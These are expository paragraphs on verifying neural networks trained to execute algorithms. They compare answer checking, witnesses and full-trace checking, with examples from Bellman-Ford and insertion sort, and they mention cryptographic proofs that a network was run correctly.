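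McConnell and colleagues show that if a program returns one of only a few possible answers, checking its answer can't be much faster than computing it. Otherwise, one could compute the answer faster by trying every possibility on the checker. For example, checking whether a string has an odd number of 1s requires reading every bit, and by then the checker could have computed the answer itself. Witnesses avoid this limit, but for yes-or-no questions, short witnesses that can be verified quickly exist only for problems in the class NP ∩ coNP. Researchers don't expect the hardest problems in NP to belong to this class.

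Veličković and Blundell propose using trained processors on vectors computed from raw data. With raw traffic data, for example, the processor may never produce a graph with explicit edge lengths, and a checker would then have nothing to compare its distances with.

Cryptographic methods can prove that a given network was run correctly on a given input, without revealing its weights. *VeriLoRA* (2025) lists several such systems, including one for the language model GPT-2. A customer can use such a proof to check that a company ran the promised network, but the network's answer may still be wrong.

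Users who rely on intermediate states have to check the whole trace. The checker applies the algorithm's transition rule to each state the network reports and compares the result with the next reported state. For Bellman-Ford, this takes as much computation as running the algorithm, whereas checking only the final distances takes about as much as one round. But the user learns whether every step was correct on that input and, if not, where the first error occurred. The network can then continue from the corrected state.

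Checking a trace, the full record of a computation, also works for algorithms whose answers have no short witness. McConnell and colleagues consider such a record a poor witness because it proves the answer correct only if the program is known to be correct. Their objection does not apply to textbook algorithms, which have already been proved correct.

The two kinds of check can give different results for the same run. The insertion-sort network that Mylonas and Spyropoulos examined had already sorted half of its test lists by step 4. A checker that checked that the output was in order and had the same items as the input would accept those lists, but one that followed insertion sort step by step would reject the run.
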